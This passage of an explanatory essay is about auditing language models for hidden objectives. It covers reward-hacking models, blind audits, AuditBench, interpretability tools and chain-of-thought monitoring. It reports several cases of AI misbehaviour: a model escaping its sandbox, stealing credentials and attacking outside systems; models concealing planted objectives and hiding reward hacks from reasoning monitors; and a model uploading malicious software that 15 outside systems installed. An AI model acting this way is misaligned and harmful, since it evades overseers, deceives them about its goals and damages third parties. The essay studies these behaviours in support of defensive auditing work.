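| Erasure | The attribute for everyone in the fitting data; TC-LEACE also needs the outcome | LEACE: no linear classifier beats a constant guess on the fitting data. Non-linear methods: none in practice | LEACE: AUC down 0.01–0.02 for Askari and Golnari, but 0.18 for a linear classifier when the attribute and disease were strongly associated. LEOPARD: about 15 points of profession accuracy | No, only a direction or subspace |
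| Direction editing | Two sets of examples that differ in the attribute, which can be artificial | None | 0.1–3.7 points on MMLU for Karvonen and Marks | No, only a direction |
| Feature ablation | None if a reviewer chooses features by reading them | None; the error term and unrecognised features remain | Small if the features are specific, larger if they mix the attribute with needed information | Yes, as far as the features are interpretable |
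| Prompting | None | None | Unpredictable; some instructions made Nguyen and Tan's models accept or reject everyone | The instruction is readable, but it removes nothing from the activations |

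## What these audits imply for finding hidden objectives in general models

A hidden objective is a goal that a model has acquired in training and that its ordinary behaviour doesn't reveal. Proxy audits offer some guidance for finding one, because the two problems arise in a similar way. But proxy audits start with information that an auditor looking for a hidden objective usually lacks. Every method for removing an attribute requires someone to name it first, and the developer of a general-purpose language model may not know what to name.

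### Two rules that fit the same training data

Suppose a developer trains a coding model on 1,000 tasks and rewards every program that passes a set of automatic tests. The developer wants the model to learn to write correct programs, but a model that learned only to pass the tests would earn the same reward. If the tests catch every faulty program, the developer can't tell from the results on these tasks which objective the model has learned. The difference appears later, on a task where the tests are weak or the model can edit them.

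The profession classifier had the same ambiguity, because both profession and gender fit the biographies it was trained on. Marks and colleagues drew this parallel when they introduced SHIFT.

*Training a misaligned reward seeker*, by Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026), describes a language model with this kind of fault. The researchers trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 of Anthropic's real training environments that they knew were vulnerable to reward hacking, which means earning reward in a way the developer didn't intend. In simulated security tests, the trained model broke out of its restricted environment, stole credentials and attacked outside systems to get an answer key. The model they started from never made such attacks. In tests with no clear grader and no reward for misbehaving, the trained model appeared aligned.

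An auditor could expose this fault by running the same task with and without a visible grader, much as an attribute swap changes only the stated race. But the auditor would first have to suspect that a grader affects the model's behaviour. Even if the behaviour differed, that might not identify the goal. In The Cognitive Revolution's *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, points out that a model with a real long-term goal could behave exactly like one that is only gaming a test.

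### What the auditor has to do without

A proxy audit has a named attribute, records of who has it and a gap in scores. An audit for a hidden objective may have none of these. Without labels, the auditor can't rank features by AUC, compare matched patients or fit an eraser. Without a gap, the auditor can't test a feature by checking whether ablating it shrinks the gap.

The auditor also doesn't know which inputs will activate the feature for a hidden objective. A race feature will be active somewhere in a few thousand hospital notes, but a feature for favouring one country's interests may never be active in conversations about cooking or code. A language model may also detect signs of a test and behave differently, whereas a chest X-ray model processes an image the same way during an audit as at any other time.

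Peng and colleagues recommend SAEs for searches like this, where nobody can name the concept in advance. To test whether such a search works, researchers plant an objective in a model and ask people who don't know the objective to find it.

### The blind audit of 2025

The best-known test of this kind appears in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues. They trained a language model on invented documents about the biases of reward models, which score answers during training. Its hidden objective was to exploit those biases, and they then trained it not to reveal this when questioned.

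Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. According to Maxim AI's *When AI Snitches*, the three teams that had the model's weights and training data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only send the model prompts, did not. The successful teams used SAEs, prompts designed to provoke the behaviour, and searches of the training data, where they found the invented documents.

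This result shows that access matters, but not that SAE features were necessary. Every successful team had both the weights and the data, so the comparison can't separate what the features contributed from what the data revealed. Measuring that would have required giving some teams only the weights and others only the data.

Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) later replaced the human teams with an AI agent in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*. The agent's success depended on interpretability tools, which examine a model's activations, and semantic search, which retrieves training documents by meaning. A hospital or employer that has bought a model can't search its training data, so it would have to rely on interpretability tools or on questioning the model.

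### Planted behaviours in 56 models

One model with one objective can't show which tools work in general. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or inventing citations about AI safety.

They planted each behaviour by training on either 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it or 40,000 documents that described it. They also used two methods to teach concealment. The milder one trained the model on answers with the confessions edited out, and the stronger one also trained it away from the original confessions. Before concealment training, the models trained on documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts and those trained on conversations on about 9%. The stronger method cut these figures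 to about 2% and 1%.

The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It could chat with the target in every set-up, and in most it had one other tool. It then made ten guesses about the planted behaviour, and another language model checked whether any of them matched. The team ran each set-up 16 times per target.

| Extra tool | Share of runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
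| None | 35.5% |
| Target continues plain text | 58.0% |
| Target writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Target continues an answer that the tool has begun | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Steering the target towards honesty | 22.3% |

For the three tools in the second to fourth rows, another language model wrote a wide range of prompts. When the investigator had to write its own prompts, these tools did no better than chat alone.

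The SAE tool ran 50 general prompts through the target, listed the most active features from a public dictionary and discarded lists with no common theme. It helped little on any type of target. As a group, the five internal tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest targets, which had learned from documents and had the milder concealment training. They lowered it by about 4 points on targets with the stronger concealment training.

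The features did help in one case. A model trained to be sceptical of AI regulation was among the easiest targets, but the agent identified it in only 1 of 16 runs by chatting. With the SAE tool, which listed features for AI governance and criticism of government, the agent succeeded in 8 runs. But it succeeded in 14 with another internal tool, the activation oracle, which is a language model trained to describe activations in words, and in 15 with each of two conversational tools.

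In another case, the agent had the right clue and didn't use it. One target, when given an impossible coding problem, wrote programs that just returned the tests' expected answers. The SAE tool listed a feature for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code.

Part of the SAE's poor result may come from the set-up. The dictionary, which the company Goodfire published in January 2025, was made for the original Llama model, so it may not fit the model under audit, like the one used on the hospital notes. General prompts may also fail to activate a feature that matters only in rare contexts. A more capable investigator might make better use of the lists, but would probably get better results from the other tools too.

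### Are planted behaviours too easy to find?

Planted behaviours can leave traces that natural ones may not. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that training on a narrow topic leaves signs of that topic in the model's activations. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, such training changes only a small, interpretable part of what a model represents, so a fault that emerges gradually over long training could be harder to find.

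Conversational tools can use these traces too. One *AuditBench* model gave uniformly positive feedback, but only to researchers from Anthropic. No internal tool revealed this, but when the model wrote user messages, it produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic, as in its training conversations. With this tool, the agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. A model whose fault came from many unrelated tasks might leave no such trace.

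*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested internal tools on behaviours that nobody had planted. The system samples 30 responses to each prompt, and an AI investigator looks for something unexpected, such as a coding error. The investigator then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measures how often the behaviour still occurs. In one case, a model seemed to make an error because a function's parameter names were misleading. If so, renaming them should prevent the error.

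The researchers then gave a second agent the original transcript and one proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. Some agents could also query an SAE, an activation oracle or a natural-language autoencoder, which writes a paragraph describing an activation. All three tools had helped in earlier audits of planted behaviours, but here the agents that had them did no better than agents that only read the transcript. This held for two target models and three families of agent.

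The tools usually described the behaviour and the part of the prompt that might have caused it, both of which were already visible in the transcript. They almost never described the causal link between the two, so they showed what information the model encoded but not whether it relied on that information.

Most of these behaviours were simple, and a hidden objective might have a clearer internal representation than a coding mistake. The tools in the test could also only read activations, so we can't conclude from it whether ablating or steering a feature would have helped. Even so, the test is strong evidence against assuming that a tool that works on planted faults will also work on natural ones.

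A more basic objection to applying these audits to general models is that harmful behaviour may not come from anything like a goal. In 2026, several Claude models attacked real computer systems during security exercises, and Anthropic found no sign of goals beyond the assigned tasks. Claude Mythos 5 seemed partly to be continuing what it had already begun. When Anthropic replayed the incident with a reminder of which systems were in scope, the model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder came last, but in 40% when three of its own turns followed the reminder. An auditor searching such a model's dictionary for a harmful objective might find none.

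### Internal features in pre-release audits

Anthropic already uses internal features when it assesses models before release, and reports the results in system cards. The card for Claude Opus 4.6 covers experiments with SAE features, activation oracles and attribution graphs, which trace how features affect one another.

The card for Claude Mythos Preview relied on them more heavily. *White-Box Interpretability*, a set of notes on that card, explains that Anthropic trained an SAE about two-thirds of the way through the model and used gradients to estimate which features affected the output. Some features were labeled "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". For Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, Anthropic also suppressed the model's internal representation of being in a test, and the model behaved deceptively more often. This is evidence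 that the model's behavior depended on that representation, which Anthropic could not have shown just by finding that a feature was active.

In the card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that the model sometimes takes reckless actions for a user, and that internal analyses indicate it knows these actions are transgressive when it takes them. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, recommend caution with such claims. If a card reports that a model "viewed" a security bypass as legitimate, readers will be reassured only if they assume the model would not have done it had it viewed the bypass differently. A tool that only reads activations provides limited evidence for that assumption. Most cards also lack a comparison with a person or model that reads only the transcript, so it is unclear how much the tools added.

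Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release audit of Mythos 5 gave no warning of misalignment as severe as the model later showed in one of the security exercises. The prompt told the model that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The model uploaded malicious software to a public library of Python packages, and 15 outside systems installed it.

Anthropic later applied natural-language autoencoders to the incident. In 44 of the 234 actions where the model's reasoning described the environment as simulated, the tool's description of the activations indicated that the environment was real. Anthropic treats this as only weak evidence that the model's statements didn't match its internal state, because the tool can produce false descriptions.

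### When written reasoning is evidence

An auditor can also read the reasoning that many language models write before they act. In *CoT Monitoring*, OpenAI found that reading it can reveal reward hacking far better than looking at the model's actions and outputs alone. Even a weaker model can do the monitoring, as GPT-4o did for o3-mini.

But training can make the reasoning less informative. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for reward hacking accidentally covered the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes the results. Over the run, signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in its reasoning. The share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

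If the 26% applies to the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Hacks not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 11 to 46, and mentioned ones fell from 89 to 80. Someone who counted only the mentioned hacks would have concluded that the problem was shrinking.

In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often. This suggests that the penalty caused the change, though the evidence comes from one small run. Dragan and Popa (2026) cite the incident in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. An earlier OpenAI study found a similar effect. A little training against the monitor improved the model's behaviour, but under enough pressure models learned to hide their intent, which is the finding the commentator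 Zvi Mowshowitz stresses in *The Most Forbidden Technique*.

An auditor needs to know whether the developer ever trained against the model's reasoning. Even then, an admission in the reasoning is stronger evidence than the lack of one. Qi and colleagues trained a model whose reasoning openly included the goal of satisfying the grader, which is good evidence of what drove its behaviour. But in the hospital-notes and hiring studies, explanations left out race even when it had changed the answer.

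Reasoning can also be biased even when it isn't penalized. Anthropic first concluded from Mythos 5's reasoning that the model believed the internet was simulated. It then showed the output of each action, without the preceding context, to separate copies of the model, which judged 79% of the outputs to come from real systems. In its reasoning during the incident, the model had clearly made that judgment for only 1% of actions. One of Anthropic's new monitors, which reads the reasoning, would have missed the attack because the reasoning led it to conclude that nothing real was at stake.

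### Which lessons carry over

Testing whether a model relies on information, as well as whether it encodes it, carries over best to general models, because an auditor can edit a language model's context and run it again. Anthropic did this at the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to uploading the package. Adding signs that the internet was real raised the share of replays in which the reasoning mentioned this possibility from about 11% to 88%. The share in which the model acted outside its permitted environment stayed at about 45%, so the action barely depended on this information.

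A stronger edit gave a different result. When one line stated outright that the host was on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by the original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to upload it. An auditor who tried only the weaker edit would have concluded that such evidence made no difference. Edits, like steering, are therefore worth testing at several strengths.

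Planted cases are also useful, provided they resemble the fault the auditor is looking for. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's audit on three models trained to sabotage the company and two harmless ones. A person working with an AI agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither of the others. But the saboteurs had no training in concealment, so the result is weak evidence about whether the audit would catch a model that hides its aims. Qi and colleagues' approach is more realistic because they created the conditions for a fault and let training determine what it would be. But this means nobody can be certain of the correct answer, whereas the answer is known when age information is planted in an X-ray model.

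When there are no attribute labels to shuffle as a control, an auditor can shuffle the answers instead. In *AuditBench*, this would mean scoring the ten guesses about one model against the behaviours planted in the others. An agent that made the same ten guesses about every model, covering 3 of the 14 behaviours, would succeed in 21% of cases without learning anything about any particular model. A tool's score is meaningful only to the extent that it exceeds the score with shuffled answers.

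The control group also has to be large enough. In another of the security incidents, Anthropic asked an internal model whether it would continue if it knew its target was real. In 210 answers, the model said it would not but carried on anyway, usually after arguing that the target was simulated. Using the natural-language autoencoder, Anthropic found consistent signs of rationalisation in 10 of these answers, but no reliable sign of it in answers where the model accepted that the target was real and stopped. However, if that comparison used only the 15 other answers to the same question, there was about a 50% chance of finding no signs even if the true rate was the same in both groups.

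Repeating the audit after further training matters at least as much for general models as it did for the eye models. In the reward-hacking experiment, the starting model would have passed a test for unauthorised attacks that the trained model failed. The auditor should recheck the tools too, since a dictionary trained on the earlier model may not represent what has changed, and a monitor that reads the reasoning may have become less reliable. Google could measure the monitor's decline because it could detect many hacks from the solutions and then check whether the reasoning mentioned them. An auditor can't make that comparison for an objective that doesn't show in the output.
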